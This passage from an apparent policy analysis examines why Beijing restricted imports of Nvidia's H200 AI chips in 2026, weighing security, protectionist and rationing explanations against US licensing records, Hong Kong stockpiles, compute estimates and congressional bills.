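A cut-off would do its damage slowly, however, because chips already installed in China would keep running. Their owners would mainly lose replacements, support and the ability to expand. A company that expects a cut-off might therefore want to buy as many H200s as possible beforehand. Refusing them makes sense only if the purchases would delay a Chinese substitute. The security argument is then very close to the protection view, because a government can support Huawei for national security as well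 as commercial reasons.

Global Times also attributed the lack of sales to Chinese companies' own choice, but Reuters' sources said in the same week that technology companies wanted the H200 and Beijing was withholding approval. AsiaOne, which carried the Reuters article, said the chips were stockpiled in Hong Kong because Beijing was reluctant to rely more on American technology. That supports the view that Beijing worried about being cut off, although the article does not quote an official saying so.

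### What Beijing did about Nvidia's chips in 2025

The backdoor accusation came about two weeks after Washington promised to let H20 sales resume. Chinese companies had been buying the chip since 2024, so if officials had found a flaw in it, they could probably have objected sooner. But the American proposals for location checks were new in 2025, which gave the regulator a reason to raise questions when it did.

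Bloomberg reported that the strictest guidance in the August notices against the H20 covered government and national security work, and applied to private companies as well as state enterprises. If officials were worried about hidden controls, they would have drawn the line roughly this way, based on what a chip was used for and not only on who owned it.

In September, the Cyberspace Administration told companies to stop testing and buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that could also be used for AI. Nvidia had designed it to stay within American export limits. According to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025), several Chinese companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands of the chips, and some had begun testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers.

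The Financial Times first reported that the instruction covered all of Nvidia's AI chips but later removed the word "all", according to the correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). The narrower version fits the security view less well, because a regulator that believed Nvidia was hiding controls in its products would have little reason to single out one workstation card. The main sign of a security motive in this case is that the instruction came from the cyberspace regulator, but the regulator published no finding against the card.

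### How the American laboratory test could add to the worry

Washington required a laboratory test before H200s left for China, and Chinese security officials could see that test as an opportunity to tamper with the chips. They would have in mind the documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which described how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installed surveillance devices in it.

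The laboratory test adds less technical risk than it might seem to. The laboratory may handle only a sample of the chips. If the American government wanted a hidden control in every H200, it would do better to put it in the design or the software, which Nvidia supplies whether or not the chips are tested. The paperwork is a more practical concern, because it requires details about sites and remote users that a location check could not reveal.

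No Chinese official or state newspaper appears to have made either complaint about the rule. The timing also suggests that the rule did not cause the purchase guidance, because officials in Beijing probably met the companies before Washington published the test requirement.

### The users Beijing reportedly planned to bar

The most direct evidence of a security motive is Bloomberg's report of 8 January 2026 that Beijing would allow commercial purchases of the H200 but bar the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises from buying it. According to The Decoder's summary, the restriction was due to security concerns. Among commercial buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance were each reportedly ready to order more than 200,000 chips.

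China had restricted an American chipmaker in this way before. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration announced that the memory maker Micron had failed a cybersecurity review. Geopolitechs reports that some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains. Private companies could still buy them, though many became cautious. A review of the H200 would have given the regulator a legal basis for a similar restriction, but it is not known to have opened one.

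A ban by type of user suits the fear of hidden controls because the harm depends on what the chip is used for. Turning off the chips that run a power grid could cause a national emergency, whereas ByteDance would lose time and money if someone turned off the chips training its next video model. Customs officers cannot easily tell these uses apart, since an identical box might be going to either user. Blocking every H200 at the border therefore stops many low-risk purchases along with the dangerous ones.

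Security officials could have given two reasons for a broader block, though none of the January reports says that they did. First, once a chip is in the country, its buyer can resell it or rent out its computing power, so a military user could get access through a commercial company. Second, large private companies hold sensitive data about hundreds of millions of people. A temporary block would have given officials time to write rules about both.

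A fear of being cut off would favor a third kind of policy, a limit on the total number of chips, because a country can lose a small supply without much harm, whoever uses it. The purchase rules that Nikkei described in January would have set such a limit, as would the July plan, under which total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000.

Later statements add little. In July, a Bloomberg article published in The Straits Times as *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) said that Beijing had cited fears that American chips could pose a cybersecurity risk, along with its concern for domestic chipmakers. The article does not specify who said this or when, so it may refer to the 2025 dispute over the H20. Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang told Bloomberg only that China opposed the "weaponisation" of technological and economic issues. The same month, a reporter asked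 commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong about H200 purchases, and he replied that he was not aware of the matter, according to the Chinese gaming site 3DM.

### Evidence against a security motive

Beijing has let some H200s in. One person told Reuters that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 by November 2026. The H200 and the H20 are both Hopper chips, so a backdoor in the design of one would probably be in the other. If officials believed there was such a backdoor, they took a serious risk by admitting even 10,000 H200s.

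James reported in August that most of the H200s Washington had licensed for each company had to stay outside mainland China. This would keep the chips off mainland networks but otherwise ease neither worry, because a hidden control would work just as well in a data centre abroad, and Washington could put pressure on the host country.

A small purchase in October is also hard to reconcile with the reported ban on military users. A university with deep ties to the Chinese military bought H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). It was probably Northwestern Polytechnical University, which chose a supplier for two H200 cards that month. Two cards may have escaped attention, or they may have qualified under the exemption for university research. Exempting a university that does military work would conflict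 with a ban on military users.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which is a larger problem for the security view. Orders from all Chinese customers had passed six million by October 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D that the regulator had told companies to cancel a year earlier, according to 권's *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (2026).

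*Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies planned to use the cards mainly for inference. A hidden control could do the most immediate damage there, because the chips process what users type and turning them off would interrupt a service in use. Beijing's July plan to favour domestic chips for inference therefore made some sense as a security measure, and admitting millions of Nvidia cards for the same work would undo it.

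Beijing is not known to have approved the orders. In September MIIT asked companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to report how many of the cards they planned to buy, and The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that Beijing might allow the purchases. But officials had also asked companies about their demand for the H200 in December 2025, a month before telling them not to buy it. The orders prove little about Beijing's position, since Chinese companies had ordered two million H200s without approval.

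One buyer, the Shenzhen-listed company Tansun Technology, disclosed on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 of the cards. According to 권, it warned investors that shortages or foreign technology restrictions might delay or reduce the delivery.

One source told Reuters that Nvidia's partners might receive only 5% to 10% of the cards they had requested, or 300,000 to 600,000 if that share applied to all six million. Nvidia planned to send early samples in December 2026 and begin commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027, so Chinese customs has not yet had to decide whether to admit the cards in large numbers.

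## Ban or pause: what the two governments allowed after January

Beijing may have meant the January instructions as a temporary hold while officials wrote rules for rationing the H200. Two reports from that week lend this some support. One of Reuters' sources said the block might change, and Nikkei Asia reported that Beijing was drafting limits on how many foreign AI chips companies could buy.

The rationing view concerns how long the block would last and what would replace it. Officials could have rationed imports for protection, bargaining or security. If they were rationing, Beijing should have approved stated numbers of chips for named companies within a few months, and those chips should have arrived while customs kept refusing the rest. Under a lasting ban, there would be no approvals, or only approvals that nobody could use. If the order was a short pause before normal trade, imports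 should have grown towards the two million chips that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered.

Testing these predictions requires considering American export licences and Chinese import approvals separately, because a company can receive no more than the lower of the two limits. If Washington allows a company 75,000 chips and Beijing allows it 10,000, the company can receive only 10,000, even if Washington raises its limit.

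### The January approvals

On 28 January, about two weeks after the customs order, four people told Reuters that China had approved purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The three companies could buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, and other companies were queuing for later approvals. One source said the approvals came during Jensen Huang's visit to China that week, according to The Standard, which carried the article. The approvals looked like the start of rationing because they covered named buyers and a stated quantity.

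But the sources said the approvals came with conditions that Beijing was still deciding. A fifth source called the licences too restrictive and said customers were not yet turning them into purchase orders.

That source did not say which restrictions were the problem. A requirement to buy domestic chips may have been one of them, because officials had discussed it and companies could not predict what an order would cost until the ratio was settled. The 400,000 figure is therefore better understood as the number of chips Beijing was willing to consider than the number it had agreed to let in.

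Washington had not licensed that many chips either. In late February, Nvidia reported having an American licence for only "small amounts" of H200s, so it could not have lawfully filled orders for 400,000 chips that month even if Beijing had settled its conditions at once.

Beijing's position seems to have hardened over the spring. In May, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the H200 had earned nothing in China so far and that she did not know whether any imports would be allowed in. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Approves NVIDIA H200 Sales to 10 Chinese Firms* (2026) summarises a Reuters report from the same month that Chinese companies had pulled back from deals after guidance from Beijing. Pressure was growing inside the government to block the purchases or review them more strictly.

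The Reuters report gave two reasons for this. The State Council had recently issued two regulations on supply-chain security, which set off a wider search for foreign dependencies in important technology. Beijing was also concerned that the arrangement giving Washington 25% of the proceeds might create security risks, because it required extra handling of the chips. The report is the best evidence that someone in the government took that risk seriously.

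The rationing view does not easily explain why the companies with approvals stopped trying to use them. If officials had already decided to admit a limited number of chips, they would probably have finalized the draft rules, and deliveries would have followed. Officials had probably not agreed in January that the chips should come in at all, and those who opposed the imports seem to have gained influence by May.

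### What Washington licensed

By May, in contrast, the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com, according to the same Reuters report. The department had also cleared distributors, including Lenovo and Foxconn. Each customer could buy up to 75,000 chips, directly from Nvidia or through an approved intermediary, but none had received any.

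In July, Reuters cited documents and two sources in reporting that three more companies had been cleared, in an article carried by The Standard. The server maker Maginfra and ZTE Kangxun Telecom, a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, could buy H200s. A subsidiary of the cloud company Kingsoft could use some AMD chips that rival the H200. Until then, the known buyers had been mostly large internet groups and electronics distributors.

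The full scale of the licensing became public on 19 November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the Commerce Department's licence records. Mast, a critic of the policy, had warned at a hearing in January that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia's chips "were sold freely" to its Communist Party, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

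Exporters asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, or about 26%. Some of the other applications may still have been pending rather than refused. The primary source is the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), which links to the records.

The US approved AI chip sales to China from December 2025 through May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had a licence for only small amounts in late February, so most of the approvals for its chips probably came in the following three months. That makes it more plausible that Jeffrey Kessler pressed his BIS staff for faster approvals, as The Information reported.

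The total covers AMD's MI325X as well as the H200, so it does not show that Nvidia's approvals had passed the ceiling of about 850,000 H200s that CNAS estimated under the American rule. It also counts permissions, and AsiaOne said it was unclear how many of them had led to shipments.

When McGuire criticised the approvals, he described them as if they were deliveries, saying that over 30% of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The committee singled out four listed companies: Tencent, with approvals for 150,000 chips, Alibaba with 75,000, Baidu with 43,000 and the carmaker BYD with 4,000. These add up to 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total approved. His percentage is right for licences, but nobody has published the same breakdown for deliveries.

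### Was the limit 75,000 or 100,000 per buyer?

Reuters reported in May that each customer could buy up to 75,000 chips. In August the Financial Times reported that Washington had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each. In the committee's figures, Alibaba's approvals come to exactly 75,000 and Tencent's to exactly twice that, which suggests that the number Reuters reported was the limit for a single licence and that Tencent had two.

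One of Tencent's two licences might have covered direct purchases and the other purchases through a distributor, or one might have been for Nvidia's chips and the other for AMD's. If Tencent obtained both licences for a single planned order, the total of 879,000 counts some chips twice. The same may be true of the applications, which came to well over the two million H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered.

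None of the four company totals matches the figure of 100,000. The records end in May and the Financial Times published its report in August, so Washington may have raised the limit in between. The newspaper's sources may also have rounded the number. The difference matters little in practice, because no Chinese company is known to have received anywhere near 75,000 chips.

### The July guidance and the August deliveries

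Beijing reportedly began to allow purchases in July, when officials told leading AI companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Each company had to say how many chips it needed and why. Officials had not yet decided on a total, but it might be fewer than 200,000, according to a Bloomberg summary, published in The Straits Times, of an 8 July report by The Information that cited two people.

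That was less than half of what Beijing had approved in January, and more companies now had to share it. Bloomberg called it a small amount for AI infrastructure, since a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The combined arithmetic speed of 200,000 H200s is also less than a quarter of that of the chips Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026.

Six days after The Information's report, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" and that shipments had begun but were "very few" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He also called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). His description covered the H200 and equivalent chips, in both mainland China and Hong Kong.

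Kessler had a reason to make the exports sound small, because members of both parties were attacking him over export controls that day. But Nvidia's accounts support him, showing very small Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended on 26 July.

The first sizeable deliveries followed within weeks. On 18 August the Financial Times reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. A few other technology companies could soon get similar shipments, according to the Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, had to approve each purchase separately.

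Measured against the January approvals, the deliveries were

20,000 ÷ 400,000 = 5%.

The two companies had used slightly more of their approvals than this figure suggests, because the 400,000 also included Alibaba's share and nobody had reported a delivery to Alibaba. But ByteDance alone had reportedly been ready to order more than 200,000 chips, so it too had received about 5% of what it wanted. Under the American limits, 10,000 chips are 13% of 75,000 or 10% of 100,000.

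Deliveries continued into the autumn. By early November, several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips, one person told Reuters. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October were equivalent to about 89,000 chips. That is 22% of the number approved in January and 45% of the 200,000 that The Information gave as a possible upper limit in July. Some of those chips may have gone to Hong Kong, so the number that reached the mainland was probably lower.

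Permission to import the chips was worth a great deal of money. At the end of October, the mainland asking price for an eight-chip server was about 4 million yuan higher than a year earlier. Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 such servers, so a company that could still buy at the old price would save

1,250 × 4 million = 5 billion yuan,

or roughly $700 million. The true saving may be smaller, but a company would still have good reason to ask for more chips than it needed and resell the rest, which may be why officials wanted each one to justify its request.

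### Why the chips could go to Hong Kong

The Financial Times reported that Beijing wanted ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers. Regulators told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong.

Hong Kong belongs to China but is a separate customs territory under the Basic Law, the city's constitutional document. It has its own customs service and sets its own trade rules. An H200 that arrives at Hong Kong's airport has not entered the mainland's customs area, so the order mainland customs reportedly gave in January does not apply to it. If the owner trucks the chip across the border to Shenzhen, mainland customs treats it as an import and can refuse it.

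Hong Kong is a separate customs territory from mainland China, but the United States has treated it as part of China for export controls since 2020. Nvidia therefore needs an American licence to send an H200 there, as it does for Shanghai. A company with an American licence but no Chinese import approval can hold its chips in Hong Kong while it waits.

It cannot easily use very many of them there. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them running at full power would need

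600,000 × 700 W = 420 megawatts,

about the output of a medium-sized gas power station, before counting cooling and the rest of the servers. Tom's Hardware reported that Hong Kong could not power the chips that Beijing wanted companies to keep there. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* made the same point in August. Permission to ship to Hong Kong was thus mostly permission to store.

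### How large the Hong Kong stockpile was

On 6 November Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Three people said Beijing had let some chips in over the previous months, but it had not approved imports in large volumes. Small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, according to the article, which AsiaOne carried.

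The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Kessler said in mid-July that very few chips had gone to the mainland or Hong Kong, so nearly all of the 600,000 would have had to arrive in less than four months. In roughly the same period, Nvidia recorded sales of only about 89,000 chips to China.

Nvidia may still have owned most of the stockpile, since a company does not normally record a sale until the customer takes control of the goods. Reuters had put Nvidia's stock at 700,000 chips in late December, and Tom's Hardware reported in August that the company was holding about 500,000, built largely for Chinese customers.

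The American tariff makes this explanation less convincing, because Nvidia has to pay it before the chips can go to China. On 600,000 chips, the non-refundable duty would be

600,000 × $6,750 = $4.05 billion.

That is a lot to spend on a possible sale that Nvidia was leaving out of its forecasts. Either the company was more confident in private than it told investors, the stockpile was smaller than 600,000 chips, or some of the chips reached Hong Kong by another route. A large stockpile in Hong Kong is plausible because regulators had directed buyers there, but its size is uncertain.

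### How well rationing fits

Events from July onwards closely match the rationing view. Companies applied for stated quantities, the NDRC decided case by case, and the chips began to arrive within weeks. By late October, deliveries had risen but were still well below 200,000. If the limit was about 200,000, most of a 600,000-chip stockpile in Hong Kong would never have reached the mainland. The stockpile therefore counts against a short pause before normal trade, but either a ban or a strict ration would have produced it.

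The first half of the year is much harder to explain as a pause while officials finished their rules. Such a pause might account for a few weeks of blocked shipments, but it does not easily explain why approvals for more than 400,000 chips led to no known deliveries for about six months, or why the total then fell by half. Beijing also never published the rules it was supposedly writing. Companies still had to apply without knowing how officials would judge their requests, much as they had in January, when officials told them to buy only what was "necessary".

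Rationing is a good description of what Beijing ended up doing, but there is much less evidence that this was the plan in January. That evidence is mainly Nikkei's report, which Reuters could not verify. The January approvals may have been an initial ration, with officials cutting the number after reviewing the risks. The May report of growing pressure inside the government is consistent with that account, but also with officials blocking the chip first and arguing afterwards about what to do with it.

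Calling the order a ban is also inaccurate for the second half of 2026, because tens of thousands of H200s appear to have entered China lawfully. For a company that wanted 200,000 chips and got 10,000, though, the restrictions differed little from a ban.

### Which government stood in the way

| Period in 2026 | American export licences | Chinese import approvals | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
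| Mid-January | New rule, applications under review | Customs order blocks the H200 | Both governments |
| 28 January to end of February | Licence for small amounts | More than 400,000 chips, conditions unsettled | Both governments |
| March to June | Approvals grow, about ten buyers cleared by May | No known deliveries | Beijing |
| July to October | 75,000 or 100,000 chips per buyer | About 10,000 chips per company | Beijing |
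| From 17 November | No reported withdrawal of licences | No large-scale approval | Nvidia's halt, for unknown reasons |

In the first weeks, either government's restrictions alone would have stopped large sales. If Beijing had lifted the customs order in February, only the small amounts that Washington had licensed could have entered China. A larger American licence would not have helped while Beijing was still deciding its conditions. American officials who blamed only Beijing were wrong about the start of the year, but right about the months that followed.

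From March, Washington was approving hundreds of thousands of chips while Beijing let in none, so Chinese approval became the obstacle. The conditions in the American rule could still have slowed a licensed sale, but ByteDance and Tencent received chips under the same rule in August, after Beijing changed its position. Even if Washington had raised its limit from 75,000 to 100,000 by then, that would not explain deliveries of 10,000, which were already below the old limit.

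Testimony from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gives another reason to doubt that the American terms deterred buyers. He told congressional investigators under oath on 2 December that a senior Commerce Department official had asked him to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy the chips. Teter sent a draft to prospective buyers and put their edits into a proposal for Washington, according to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), which cites the transcript. Buyers who had helped shape the terms had less reason to reject them, although the final licences may have been stricter than the proposal.

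The most recent period is the hardest to judge because Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping. The company told Reuters it had stopped "despite receiving some licenses", which suggests that Washington had not formally withdrawn permission. Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, but it had been letting in small lots, and Nvidia had just reported its best quarter for licensed sales to China. Neither government is known to have ordered the halt.

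Political pressure in the United States may have led Nvidia to stop the sales, although American law did not require it to. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the allegations surrounding Huang's resignation had drawn more scrutiny to Nvidia's sales in China. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The remark was general and could have referred to either government. Alternatively, Nvidia may have stopped because it had filled all the orders Beijing had approved and saw no sign of more.

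In testimony that two House committees published on 7 December, Teter said he knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China to verify where the H200s it had shipped had ended up. Responsibility for export controls was spread among several executives, with none in overall charge, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). Nvidia's sales figures therefore cannot show how many of the chips are running in mainland data centres and how many are still in Hong Kong.

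## What the order means for American export policy

The American argument over the H200 was mostly about what would happen once Chinese companies had it. Supporters of the sales expected China to become dependent on Nvidia, while opponents expected it to catch up with the United States in AI. The January instructions complicated both positions because Beijing was turning away many of the chips.

### The case for selling

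David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued for chip sales to China before the H200 was on offer. In July 2025 he defended the return of the weaker H20, saying that the United States was "not selling the latest and greatest chips to China" but could use the H20 to hold back Huawei, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) summarises Sacks's theory that Washington keeps more leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips than if China has a reason to build its own. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, told Semafor that the administration wanted to ensure "the dominance of the American tech stack", meaning the chips and software that AI runs on.

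The administration also thought the sales carried little risk. Trump approved the H200 after concluding that Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance, according to one person familiar with the deliberations cited in Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials had considered everything from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market to overwhelm Huawei.

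These two arguments are hard to combine. If Huawei's systems were as good as Nvidia's, Chinese companies would have little reason to switch and Huawei would lose few sales. If the H200 were good enough to take Huawei's customers, it would also give China something it lacked.

### The case against selling

Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January, the day Reuters reported the customs order. He said the H200 "will help China supercharge its military modernization" in areas including nuclear weapons, cyberwarfare and autonomous drones. In his statement, published as FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), he also warned that the chips would help subsidised Chinese companies compete with American AI developers and cloud providers.

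Some of those developers agreed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared the exports to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Khawam points out that AI developers also have a commercial interest, because they compete with the Chinese companies that would get the chips.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, disputed the claim that Huawei had caught up in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 December 2025. He wrote that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 beat Nvidia's NVL72 system only by using more than five times as many chips. He argued that total computing power mattered more than the performance of one system, and that the United States had about 75% of the world's supply.

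A group of senators challenged Lutnick by quoting his confirmation hearing, where he said that China should "stop using our tools to compete with us", according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden.

Beijing's limits do more to reduce the worry that China's AI industry will overtake America's than the worry about military use, because even a relatively small number of chips could be militarily useful. Ten thousand H200s are a small purchase for ByteDance but could be a large one for a weapons laboratory.

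### "They're rejecting our chips"

On 12 December 2025, four days after Trump's announcement and a month before the customs order, Sacks told Bloomberg Television that China was "rejecting our chips", he thought because it wanted "semiconductor independence". He said the United States had planned to sell "lagging" chips to "take market share away from Huawei", but "the Chinese government has figured that out". He still defended the decision to sell, according to *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*, a Bloomberg article carried by Transport Topics.

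There was little evidence for "rejecting" at the time. According to the version of the article in Advisor Perspectives (2025), Sacks wrote the next day that he had been referring to the Financial Times report that Beijing was discussing limited access. The customs order a month later fitted his remark much better. Chinese officials also had little need to guess at the aim of holding back Huawei, since Sacks had described it in an interview five months earlier.

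### What the refusal shows

Beijing's refusal partly supports Sacks's premise. Officials who thought Huawei could easily outsell Nvidia would have had less reason to keep the H200 out. But the refusal shows only what they feared, and they may have been wrong. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, based on orders it already had. Chinese chipmakers were selling almost everything they could make, so H200 imports might have taken few sales from Huawei that year.

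Pottinger, by contrast, called it a myth that China could become "addicted" to American chips. He quoted Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association as saying that "the purpose of importing [technology] is to catch up better". On this view, Beijing would use Nvidia's chips until it could replace them. Pottinger also cited an estimated $145 billion in state funding for China's chip industry since 2014. Having spent that much, Beijing was unlikely to abandon its own chips for H200s, especially after Washington cut off the H20 in April 2025.

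Events since July 2026 best fit a narrower reading, in which Beijing allows in the foreign chips it most needs for training and reserves as much inference as it can for domestic chips. This explains the July guidance and the small deliveries that followed. It explains the first half of the year less well, because no H200s are known to have arrived then, even for training. Beijing has probably accepted a little dependence where Huawei is weakest while limiting how far that dependence can grow. This reading will need revising if customs admits millions of RTX Pro 5500 cards for inference.

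A training-only policy is a poor result for Sacks's strategy. Huawei has few training customers to lose, so each H200 takes little business from it but helps Chinese AI developers with training, the work that limits them most. The small number of chips reduces both the risk to the United States and any leverage Washington gains.

### How much computing power was at stake

Beijing approved about 400,000 H200s in January, and ByteDance and Tencent had received about 20,000 by August. Each chip performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the totals are

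400,000 × 989.5 trillion ≈ 396 million trillion operations per second

20,000 × 989.5 trillion ≈ 20 million trillion operations per second.

ChinaTalk explains that researchers usually measure national computing capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by an H100's. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because the measure does not account for the H200's better memory.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total compute. One analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and arrived at 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much compute China's AI companies needed and arrived at 2.8 million, but warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

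Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. That share is roughly one million H100-equivalents if about 20 million had been sold by then, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Together, the two estimates come to about 1.7 million, and cloud access may account for much of the gap between that and ChinaTalk's total.

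Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That share would be about 14 million H100-equivalents if the world total was 20 million, or about 11 million if the total was just over 15 million, an earlier Epoch AI count reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

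| Chips | Share of China's 2.7 million | Share of the five American companies' 14 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 delivered by August | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| About 89,000, from Nvidia's sales in the quarter to 25 October | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| 400,000 approved by Beijing in January | 15% | 2.8% |
| 879,000 approved by Washington by May, counted as H200s | 33% | 6.2% |

The 400,000 chips would have been a substantial gain for China but would have left it far behind the United States. Opponents often had much larger sales in mind. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, warned that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself. That many chips would exceed China's whole estimated capacity and would be about three and a half times the ceiling CNAS calculated under the January rule.

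National totals can still understate the effect of extra H200s on training. A large training run needs thousands of similar chips in one place, and many of China's existing chips are already running models for users or belong to companies that would not pool them. An extra 100,000 H200s at one leading developer could matter more for training than the same number spread across the country.

Beijing kept out about 380,000 of the chips it had approved, with computing power equal to 14% of China's estimated total. For several months, this gave American opponents of the sales most of what they wanted, although Congress had not yet passed any of their bills.

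### Chips that never reach the border

Instead of importing chips to train models, Chinese companies can rent chips in data centres abroad, where Chinese customs has no control over them.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the potential rental supply at about 9 million H100-equivalents. This is the 20 million sold, minus chips that went to China or to companies without a cloud business, and minus capacity set aside for leading American AI developers. The 380,000 missing H200s equal about 4% of this supply, although other customers already use much of it.

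It is unclear how much computing capacity Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know unless it requires cloud companies to identify their customers. But demand appeared to be rising in November 2026, when Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were seeking more Nvidia-powered capacity abroad because they feared new American restrictions, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

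Washington has more leverage over Chinese developers when they rent chips abroad than when they buy them. An H200 in Shanghai keeps working if the United States changes its policy, but a cloud company in Malaysia may have to cut off its Chinese customers. If the customs order pushed more training abroad, it kept Chinese developers writing software for Nvidia's chips and made them more vulnerable to American decisions, the opposite of what Beijing wanted.

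### How Congress responded

Congress was trying to limit chip sales to China before Beijing blocked them. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. Khawam writes that negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

On 4 December 2025, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act. According to *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025), the bill would have required the Commerce Department, for at least 30 months, to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than those it already allowed China to buy. The sponsors presented the bill as writing Trump's own limits into law, but four days later Trump abandoned those limits by offering China the H200. *SAFE Chips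 Act of 2025* (LegiList, 2025) records no action on the bill after its referral to the Banking Committee.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January, a week after the customs order became public. The committee's version would have cancelled existing licences and banned exports of Blackwell-class chips to China. The Commerce Department would have had to give Congress 30 days' notice before approving an H200 licence, and Congress could have blocked the sale by passing a resolution in that time.

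That power is limited because a president can veto the resolution, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he wanted. The bill copies the procedure for arms exports, under which members have introduced about 300 resolutions since the 1970s without blocking a sale, according to Khawam. He sees more value in making the government reveal and defend its decisions.

Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that Republicans on the committee also rejected a Democratic amendment stating that H200 sales endangered national security. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, said he wished the bill "directly prohibited the sale of H200s" but voted for its "guardrails".

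Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced a similar bill in the Senate in April. In July Banks got a softer version into the Senate's defence bill for 2027. It would ban exports of the most advanced chips for 18 months and require the Commerce Department, before licensing exports of weaker ones, to certify that they would not reduce American supply, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

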